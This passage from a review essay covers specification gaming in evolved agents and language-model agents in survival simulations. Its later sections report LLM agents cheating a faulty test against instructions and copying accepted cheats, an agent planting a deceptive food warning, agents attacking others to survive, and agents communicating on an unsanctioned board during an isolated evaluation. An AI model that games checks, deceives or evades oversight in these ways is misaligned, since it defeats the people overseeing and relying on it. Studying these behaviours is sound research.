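H(m) is the uncertainty about which message the speaker will send, and H(m | x) is the uncertainty that remains once its experience x is known. The speaker should therefore vary its messages, but in a way that depends largely on what it has experienced. Listeners were encouraged to maximise:

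Σ_a |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|

This compares the probability of each action a with and without the messages (x′ is the same experience with the messages removed), so each agent had a reason to use the channel before the other did.

They tested these goals in two games. In the first, a speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener must give the sum. A listener that guessed would be right only about one time in ten. The second game is a treasure hunt on a grid. They report that agents with the added goals communicated more consistently and performed better.

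They also warn that most ways of satisfying these goals bring little reward in the game. In the food example from the table above, a speaker that calls only at food, which is present 20% of the time, conveys 0.50 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If it called only when facing north or east, which might be half of the time, it would convey 0.69 nats. A reward for information alone would favour the second call, even if nobody had any use for it.

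A speaker trained to send informative messages will score well on a test of whether its messages are informative, so the score is no longer evidence that informative messages arose for another reason. The game's reward is still a separate check because it doesn't include the added goals.

Jaques and colleagues measured an agent's influence on another agent's next action. The later *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a bonus for affecting the other agent's next state. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents instead seek control over their own future states. The paper notes that agents receive a reward for influence whether or not the influence benefits anyone.

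### Moving a signal from two dimensions to three

A signal that earns points in one simulator may be of little use in another. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved two robots to find food and signal to each other in a flat world without realistic physics. The robots were then tested on the same task in a three-dimensional simulator with friction and inertia. Montes-Gonzalez kept the evolved networks unchanged but adjusted some of their inputs and the robots' wheel movements.

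One robot reached the food in one of 30 trials and the other in none. These low counts depend partly on the 8 cm cut-off. The reported closeness values imply that the first robot came within 9 cm in seven of its 29 failures. The second usually stayed much farther away.

To help the second robot, Montes-Gonzalez then replaced its sense of where the food was with the direction of its signalling partner. The robot came closer to the food in seven trials but still never reached it. Montes-Gonzalez infers that poor navigation, and not only a lack of information, held the robot back. That is plausible, but the change also took information away. Before the change, the robot may have had little use for a signal, like the robots with a compass in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*.

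In the later transfer experiment, where the signal made no measurable difference to success, Montes-Gonzalez evolved the robots further in three dimensions. A robot's fitness was the sum of these points over an episode, along with some smaller terms for avoiding obstacles:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the food | 150,000 × distance gained |
| Being stuck | −100 per decision |
| Approaching a signalling partner faster than the food | 20,000 |
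| Signalling at the food before the partner arrives | 750 per decision |
| Staying silent at the food before the partner arrives | −2,500 per decision |
| Completing the task | 3,000,000, or 900,000 if the robots arrive too far apart in time |

The score rewards both sending and responding. A robot that waits at the food for 60 decisions earns 45,000 points if it signals throughout and loses 150,000 if it stays silent. The experimenter also tripled the signal's effect on part of the network, because the signal had previously had little influence on the robots' behaviour.

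Montes-Gonzalez reports that the signals' function in both simulators was to help stuck robots move again. In the longest three-dimensional episodes, stuck robots got free at 12.2% of decisions when they heard a signal and at 1.5% when they did not. The difference was larger in two dimensions, but that comparison relies on a single evolved pair.

Montes-Gonzalez calls this function emergent because neither the reward for signalling nor the reward for approaching explicitly covers being stuck. But a stuck robot has to get free before it can approach its partner and earn 20,000 points, so the score rewarded the function indirectly. The robots had also evolved for at least 150 generations in three dimensions, so the function could have developed again there instead of carrying over.

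To help show whether the signal is useful enough to last, researchers could remove the rewards for signalling and approaching, as well as the rule that forces robots to signal, and then let evolution continue. If the robots still signalled and still did worse when muted, the rewards would have served only to start communication. If the signal disappeared, the rewards had probably been maintaining it.

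## How evolving populations exploit the measure they are selected on

Specification gaming can distort a study of communication even if signals are not part of the score. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the everyday example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies another student's work.

Populations reach such behaviour without foresight, because evolution tries many variants and keeps those that score well for whatever reason. Suppose one random variant in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the score. An experimenter who checks 20 controllers by hand will almost certainly miss it. But Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 robots for 500 generations, which makes 500,000 tests. If each robot were an independent draw, the chance of never hitting the flaw would be 0.99999^500,000, or about 0.7%. Once one agent exploits a flaw, its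 offspring inherit the behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* adds that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the behaviour the experimenter wanted.

### Why the top scorer is overestimated

A winner's score is usually too high even if the score has no loophole. An agent's score in a limited number of trials is:

score = true value + error

An agent's score is its true value, which is the average it would get over endless trials, plus an error due to luck in the trials it was given. Suppose 100 controllers all have a true value of 0.50, and luck shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.63 on average, although the controller that gets it is no better than the rest.

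Now suppose the controllers do differ, and their true values also have a standard deviation of 0.05. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, and so for half of the winner's lead over the average:

| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

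Picking the best of more candidates is stronger selection. It finds better controllers, but the overestimate also roughly doubles between the first row and the last. In general:

overestimate = i × σ_e² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

Here σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, and i is how many standard deviations the winner's score lies above the mean (1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 in the three rows). Running four times as many trials halves σ_e. The best of 100 would then score 0.64 and have a true value of 0.61, so the winner would be better and its score more accurate.

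Experimenters can run only so many trials. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, notes the same limit in standardized tests, which can contain only so many questions. Montes-Gonzalez scored each pair of robots in six episodes per generation and warns that using so few episodes biased the best scores upward.

Some errors in the measure come from an agent's own behaviour. Children inherit the error along with the behaviour, so selection can increase it generation after generation. Such errors can arise from something the rules leave out, a difference between the test and normal life, faults in the simulator, or a channel nobody planned. Luck does not build up in this way, because children don't inherit their parents' lucky trials.

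### Offspring as free energy

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a simulated world from the early 1990s whose agents can see, eat, mate and fight. Everything they do uses energy, which they regain by eating plants or carcasses. Two agents have a child if they overlap and both activate a neuron for mating.

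In early versions of the simulation, parents gave none of their own energy to their children, so every birth added energy to the world. If two parents have 100 units each and a newborn starts with 50, the birth raises the family's total from 200 to 250, and the parents can gain energy by killing and eating the child.

Yaeger called some of the populations that evolved "indolent cannibals". These agents hardly moved away from their parents and offspring, and they mated with each other, fought, and ate the dead. Yaeger then made parents supply a newborn's energy from their own, so that eating a child could at most return the energy they had given it. After that, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where agents that moved poorly tended to collect.

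Yaeger tested whether the agents bred children for food by removing the food that dead agents normally leave behind. Cannibal-like populations still evolved. Their main advantage was that a crowd always contained a mate. This advantage was probably increased because births took no energy from the parents, so an agent surrounded by mates could have one child after another.

### Slow when tested, fast otherwise

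The collection of anecdotes also reports a case from Avida, a platform where short programs copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Programs in Avida can also evolve to copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, which would confuse the result, so he tried to block such improvements. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

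Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* compares this to "playing dead" in front of a predator. In the normal environment, the same programs copied themselves quickly.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because programs evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half of the time has an even chance of looking slow during the test. If it passes, it can copy faster from then on. Suppose it leaves 1.5 times as many copies per round as its rivals. If the test removes half of such mutants, the survivors make up the loss within two rounds (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125),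 provided that their descendants do not face the test again.

In the fix that worked, Ofria tracked copying speeds along each line of descent, without a separate test, and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Energy from faulty physics

A physics simulator advances in small time steps and calculates what has moved or collided in each one. To save computing time, the simulator that Nick Cheney and colleagues used to evolve soft robots took longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable.

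Some robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots extra energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size, added damping where robots touched the ground, and changed how the program set the time step.

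Karl Sims had met a similar problem when evolving virtual swimmers in the 1990s. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in 70 steps. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

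### A circuit that picked up radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports an experiment with real electronics. A computer used programmable switches to connect ten transistors in different ways and scored each circuit on its measured output. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times per second without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing.

Random circuits almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave selection nothing to work with. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

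fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k is a constant. The second term rewards a steady frequency close to the target.

Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks of the circuit board serving as an aerial. The waves were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling for these circuits to earn a good score.

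Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some needed the oscilloscope as a path to ground, and some oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't practically produce a new sense like this, because its programmer must specify in advance everything that can affect an agent. Their argument is convincing for radio waves, which exist in a simulation only if somebody programs them. But agents in software can still affect each other in unplanned ways. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, once scored candidates by comparing their output with files that held the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all of its peers perfect scores.

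### Selection without a score

Survival-only selection removes the score and any flaw in its formula. But the experimenter still decides how agents gain energy, what a birth uses up and what kills them, and these rules determine which behaviour leads to more offspring.

PolyWorld shows that the absence of a score may change little. When a population can't yet sustain itself, the program may choose which agents to breed by scoring them on eating, mating, moving and living long. Once births keep up with deaths, there is "no fitness function except survival", in Yaeger's words, although agents must also find mates. Yaeger reports the cannibals only in populations that had reached this stage.

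Agents also evolved behaviours that nobody had asked for but that suited the layout of their world. In one world whose edges wrapped around, agents evolved to run straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to persist. In worlds with solid edges, many ran along the edge, where they met other runners and the carcasses of earlier ones. Where the edge was a deadly drop, a population survived by turning rapidly.

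Survival is also a noisy measure. In Reggia and colleagues' grid world, a signaller lived for about 65 steps on average. If 200 equally good agents with this average lifespan had a constant risk of death and no maximum age, the longest-lived would last about 380 steps through luck alone. Even without a score, an experimenter can overestimate the agents that happen to live longest.

### Was the agent wrong or the experimenter?

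One can argue that none of these populations failed. Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, quotes Yaeger's cautious conclusion that PolyWorld's organisms had "evolved adaptive strategies for living in this environment." Biologists who breed proteins for practical purposes have a similar rule, that you get what you select for. The cannibals adapted to a world in which Yaeger had mistakenly let parents give birth without losing energy.

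Selection depends on which agents leave offspring, not on what the experimenter wants, so a population can adapt well to a simulated world without producing a result relevant to the experimenter's question. When Antoine Cully's team evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk after damage, they thought it impossible to walk with no foot touching the ground. A simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. This was as unexpected as the vibrating robots, but it did not rely on faulty physics, so it was a discovery rather than an exploit.

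Similarly, if agents stay silent because reproduction uses none of the parent's resources, their silence is a real result about a world with that rule, but it would be false to present it as a result about survival in general.

### False findings about communication

A badly chosen measure can suppress signals that would otherwise spread, as the food score did to alarm calls in Reggia and colleagues' world. A gap in the energy rules could do so as well. PolyWorld's agents could brighten the front of their bodies, which others could see. But Yaeger points out that the cannibals, the runners and the turning agents would have managed just as well without vision. A light can't become a signal if agents gain nothing by looking. (Yaeger had neither found nor looked for evidence that any agents communicated this way.)

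A flaw in the test can also make signals unnecessary. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were edible. Some networks did very well with almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The program had always presented food and poison in turn, so a network could alternate between eating and refusing without looking at the object. In a communication experiment with the same flaw, where only the sender can tell food from poison, the receiver could score perfectly by alternating, and muting the sender would not change the score. The experimenter might conclude that agents do not evolve to share information about food, when the receiver did not need any.

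Signals can also appear, or seem useful, for reasons unrelated to listeners. A bonus for every call can produce constant noise, and so could a programming error. If a program contained the sign error printed in Witkowski and Ikegami's energy formula, signalling would spread even among agents that cannot hear.

Overestimation can make a useless signal look valuable. Suppose an experimenter picks the best of 100 controllers, records its score of 0.68, and then runs new trials with the signal off, where it scores 0.59. The drop of 0.09 could come entirely from overestimation, because the winner's score in the example above would fall by that much in new trials even if it had never used a signal. Montes-Gonzalez avoided this problem by using new episodes to test with the signal both on and off.

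A signal can persist after it has stopped being worthwhile. In a simulation platform called Aevol, researchers let organisms evolve to secrete a molecule that benefited their neighbours, then made secretion reduce the producer's fitness more. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them in every repeat of this second stage. In those populations, the genes often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to do serious damage. A call that lowers the caller's fitness could persist in the same way. So if signals continue after an experimenter removes the reward for them, this is evidence, but not proof, that they are useful.

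*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports, citing a personal communication, that some competing robots in Mitri and colleagues' experiments still lit up after finding food, but drove behind it so that others could not see the light. Counting flashes near food would have wrongly classed these robots as honest.

### Signals as measures that senders exploit

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such cases share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator has a goal that it can't measure directly, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French officials paid for rat tails because they wanted fewer rats. People cut off the tails and apparently let the rats go, and some began to breed rats.

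John and colleagues argue that there is pressure toward failure when a proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal equally well. No one has to cheat on purpose, since selection among random variants is enough. They also suggest that failure becomes more likely as a system becomes more complex, but say this still needs rigorous testing.

Their examples include animal signals. A peahen benefits from a mate that will give her healthy offspring, but she can't inspect his genes. She chooses by his plumage, which makes her the regulator and the plumage her proxy. Males whose plumage suggests better genes than they have can then become more common.

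A food call is also a proxy that can be exploited. The receiver needs food, treats the call as a sign of it, and rewards or harms the caller by coming. Floreano and colleagues' unrelated robots exploited such a proxy when they lit up away from the food. The experimenters selected those robots on a foraging score, which was itself a proxy, so in a single experiment a population may exploit the score while its members exploit each other's responses.

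John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator limits how far a proxy can drift from its goal. Receivers are under such selection, which is why the robots' attraction to blue light weakened. But a fitness function does not evolve, so its flaws remain until the experimenter notices them.

Some proxies remain useful under selection. A signal that is physically tied to what it indicates, which biologists call an index, can't be faked. Other proxies inflate but stay informative. If every caller becomes twice as loud, the loudest calls can still come from the best food sites, and receivers only need to raise the loudness at which they respond.

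### What experimenters can do

The standard way to correct for lucky scores is to retest in new episodes. Montes-Gonzalez took the top-scoring robots from the last ten generations, compared them in 12 episodes not used in their evolution, and tested the best in another 100. The last step matters because choosing the best of ten again overestimates its performance, though by less.

Testing agents in new episodes won't catch a flaw that every episode shares. PolyWorld's cannibals, for example, would have done just as well in a new copy of the same world. To catch such a flaw, the experimenter has to check the rules themselves. Yaeger later had PolyWorld plot the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum. The plot should settle at zero if the world conserves energy.

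Simulated physics allows similar checks. Montes-Gonzalez found that the simulator's collision engine made the robots 5% too fast and corrected their wheel size. Halving the time step then left their speed almost unchanged. In the spring example, halving the step would roughly halve the energy gained per second, so a behaviour that relied on this error would change noticeably.

Noise can remove exploits that need precise conditions. A robot that relies on an exact sequence of twitches will fail if its motors vary. But noise also makes the scores depend more on luck. In the example with 100 candidates, doubling the standard deviation of the error would lower the winner's true value from 0.59 to 0.56, unless the experimenter also ran more trials. Randomness also did not stop Ofria's programs, which evolved to pass the test by chance.

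Varying the world is often more effective, because it removes regularities that agents could use instead of solving the task. Ellefsen and colleagues solved their problem by presenting food and poison in random order. Varying the hardware might remove such regularities for evolved circuits. When the experimenters swapped the transistors in Layzell's oscillators for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that specialise in an unchanging habitat. They warn that constraining evolution to produce more predictable circuits could prevent the unusual designs they hoped to find.

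Changing a score to prevent one exploit can allow another. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before. The trick became obvious only when Krcah watched them move.

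Reggia and colleagues suggested counting successful escapes from predators as an alternative score for their grid world, but this could have a similar flaw. An agent that called would attract more predators, and if it usually got away, it would score higher than a silent agent that predators never noticed. Alarm calls might then spread because they attract predators. Nunley scored the share of attacks an agent survives, which removes the reward for being attacked more often.

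## Language-model agents that must survive

Since 2025, researchers have also put language models into simulated worlds with food, energy and death. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of human text. The simulator gives the model a text description of an agent's surroundings, and the model outputs an action and often a message.

Most of the agents described so far began silent or with random networks, but language-model agents begin with a shared language. In the payoff table for callers and listeners, they start in the cell where finders call and neighbours listen. Researchers usually freeze the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so selection can't change how the model itself produces or understands messages. They can therefore use these worlds to study when agents use a language they already have and who benefits, but not how a first signal evolves.

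"Survival" can mean three things in these studies. An experimenter can instruct agents to survive, which may change their behaviour but does not select among them. A resource limit removes agents that run out of energy, but if no copies replace them, the population only shrinks. Selection for survival happens only when the survivors leave copies that inherit whatever helped them survive.

### Selected without instructions

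Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used this last kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany each problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Selection therefore acted on profit as well as survival. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory.

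In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents lost 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a control where the program replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so rewording alone does not explain the fall.

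With the token charge, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. One that writes 160 tokens loses 60 per round and lasts until the seventeenth. In Sober's terms, there was selection for short answers, with selection of wrong ones as a side effect. Some evolved prompts contained instructions to show no reasoning, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory".

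These agents could not communicate with each other, so the experiment does not test signalling. It shows that selection can change how much a frozen model writes, by changing its prompt. If the agents could send messages, the same design could test whether prompts that encourage messaging become more common.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an exception to frozen weights. A language model writes a genome that builds and trains its offspring, and copying errors act as mutations. In longer lineages, content under selection adapted while neutral content drifted. But the models that evolve this way are very small and specialised. When the experimenters used the weights themselves as the genome, mutations broke the models' ability to copy themselves, and populations either deteriorated or stopped mutating.

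### Instructed to survive

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) comb

ines an instruction to survive with a resource limit. Its agents do not reproduce, so nothing evolves. Five agents, each running a different model, play for 30 rounds. In each round they can choose from 12 exam questions, called jobs, each worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent can also donate energy, or stay idle for 10 units. An agent with no energy shuts down, and only a donation can reactivate it.

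Agents also use energy whenever they write:

energy used = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

Size is roughly the number of parameters (weights) in billions. Writing 1,000 tokens uses 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units for a model of size 4, and 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45 units for one of size 9. The larger models also wrote more. In a competitive version without the size penalty, the largest used 153 units per round, or about 10,000 tokens, two to three times as many as each of the small models.

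Each round begins with a discussion, in which every active agent recommends an action for itself and for each of the others. The recommendations are not binding, but writing them uses energy. In the competitive version, Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy. In the cooperative version, they told agents to maximise the total energy of the group. They ran each version five times with the discussion and five times without it. The table shows average results per run:

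| | Competitive | Cooperative | Competitive, no discussion | Cooperative, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds active: Gemma4-E4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Rounds active: Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Rounds active: Qwen3.5-4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Rounds active: Qwen3-8B (size 8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Rounds active: Qwen3.5-9B (size 9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 |
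| Total, out of 150 | 109.2 | 112.2 | 132.8 | 142.8 |
| Times agents chose the same job | 12.8 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 21.4 |

With the discussion, cooperating agents donated but competing agents never did. When cooperating, Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations. Almost all the donations went to the two large models, which stayed active longer as a result, while two of the small models sometimes shut down.

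Donating did little for the group. Total activity hardly changed, and multiplying the published averages suggests that cooperating groups earned roughly a fifth less from jobs than competing ones, though results varied a lot between runs, so this estimate is uncertain. The largest model earned only 0.36 units from jobs for every unit it spent, so 100 units donated to it would earn about 36. The donor also gave up its own chance to do a job that round.

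Agents stayed active longer without the discussion. The largest model's energy use in the competitive version fell from 451 to 223 units per round. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless argue that discussion helps agents coordinate, because without it agents collided (chose the same job) more often. Much of that increase may have occurred simply because more agents were active and could collide. When Hansen and colleagues kept the discussion but removed the size penalty, all five agents stayed active and collided 19 to 20 times per run, almost as often as without discussion. They suggest that agents with plenty of energy have less reason to avoid collisions, but it is at least as plausible that the discussion prevented few collisions.

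Agents can't opt out of the discussion, so these results show the energy that talking uses, but not whether agents would choose to talk. An agent that read the recommendations without writing any would save energy, like the silent agents in Witkowski and Ikegami's swarm. If agents in this world reproduced, silent ones might become more common.

Competing agents sometimes used the discussion for their own benefit. They asked rivals for donations, and they recommended the same job to several others more often than cooperating agents did. But they seldom gave up a turn to harm others. When Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units to cancel a job's reward, only one of the five did so, four times in total.

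Hansen and colleagues told their agents how much energy each token used, yet the large models kept using more energy than they earned. Pilgrim and colleagues gave their agents no such information, but answers still became shorter because wordy prompts left fewer copies. Since the models and tasks differ, this comparison only suggests that instructing agents to survive is no substitute for selecting them.

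### Writing that outlives the writer

The world of *TerraLingua* (2026) combines a resource limit with reproduction. It starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents die when their energy runs out or after 100 time steps. An agent can use energy to create a child, which inherits its parent's personality traits, such as agreeableness and dominance, with random changes. Selection can therefore act on personality, but every agent runs the same frozen model.

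At each step, an agent chooses one action and can also broadcast a message to the agents it can see. One action is to leave a text, called an artifact, which others can read, edit, carry or destroy. Agents wrote greetings, lists of food sites, plans for dividing territory and, in one run, a series of commands followed by manifestos against those commands.

The experimenters varied the conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps for each:

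| Condition | Average steps before the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents cannot perceive artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |

Populations lasted longest when agents could not perceive artifacts. The experimenters suggest this was because these agents had less information to process. Run lengths varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that reading artifacts helped populations survive.

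Being able to read artifacts did seem to affect how agents treated each other. Agents that couldn't read them shared less, were aggressive more often and split into more groups, about 17 per run. They also rarely built on earlier ideas. This evidence is weaker than the survival times because another language model labelled the behaviour from the logs.

Agents still wrote more than three artifacts each when nobody could read them, although writing used a turn that they could have spent moving toward food. Much of the writing therefore did not depend on having readers, and probably came from the model's training together with a prompt that offered writing as an action.

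Encouraging creativity had an effect much like a bonus for every call. Agents wrote almost twice as much as in the standard condition, but they neglected food and reproduction, and the average population died out in little more than one lifetime.

Agents occasionally deceived each other. One left an artifact called "FoodWarning1", which said that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep others away. Floreano and colleagues' robots evolved misleading light signals over many generations, but a language model can produce a false warning without evolving to do so, because its training text contains many examples of people lying.

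### Scarcity and trade

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested how scarcity affects cooperation. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. In a simulated world called the Survival Arena, 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet gather food, move, trade and attack on a nine-by-nine grid. Each agent uses a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and dies when it runs out. In these runs, the agents do not reproduce and receive no advice on strategy.

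| Upkeep | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. The total number of trades does peak there, but the game with an upkeep of 7 lasted only 20 turns. Agents in that game traded almost as often per turn as at the peak, and trades made up a slightly larger share of their actions (9.5% compared with 8.4%). Scarcity apparently reduced trade mainly because agents died. Most pressure levels were run only once, so the peak could also be partly due to chance.

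Pasichnyk also ran one game in which food was easy to get and agents competed to reproduce. The agents never attacked each other and sent eight messages. Pasichnyk contrasts this with the lack of messages under survival pressure, but only the version with reproduction let agents send messages. The lack of messages therefore doesn't show whether communicating would have helped, and the same is true of Bejjani and colleagues' large worlds, where agents could not call.

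Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let agents send messages under extreme scarcity. They did not instruct the agents to survive, but told them they would die if their energy ran out. In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%. Each model probably had only six trials, since five out of six is 83.3%.

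Some agents announced their attacks. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Sending a message used a unit of energy, and an apology gained the attacker nothing, so selection for survival would tend to remove such messages. Masumori and Ikegami trace the agents' survival behaviour to human writing in the training data, which could also explain the apologies.

When GPT-4o was told that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 16.7%, although the energy rules were the same. A resource limit may therefore affect a language model partly through how the model interprets the situation, whereas a neural network that evolved in a grid world has no such interpretation.

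### Cheating that spreads by contact

In evolving populations, specification gaming spreads because offspring inherit it, but language-model agents can also copy it from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Their weights were fixed, and no agent had to survive or reproduce. Each had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

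Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen other agents' work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

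Some problems may have tempted all the agents to cheat, whatever they saw others do, so the experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw are better evidence of copying. When the record included one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

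A submission in the record resembles a cue because its author wrote it to pass a test, not to inform teammates. When the cheater also recommended the method in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, almost the same as the 54 that cheated without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18 of 84. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

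Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, and the cheat also shows agents a method that works.

The effect carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency therefore seems to largely disappear when the conversation ends.

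Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Overall cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so contact with a cheater does not always spread cheating.

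Vaid gave the agents a shared record, but agents can also find channels that nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them.
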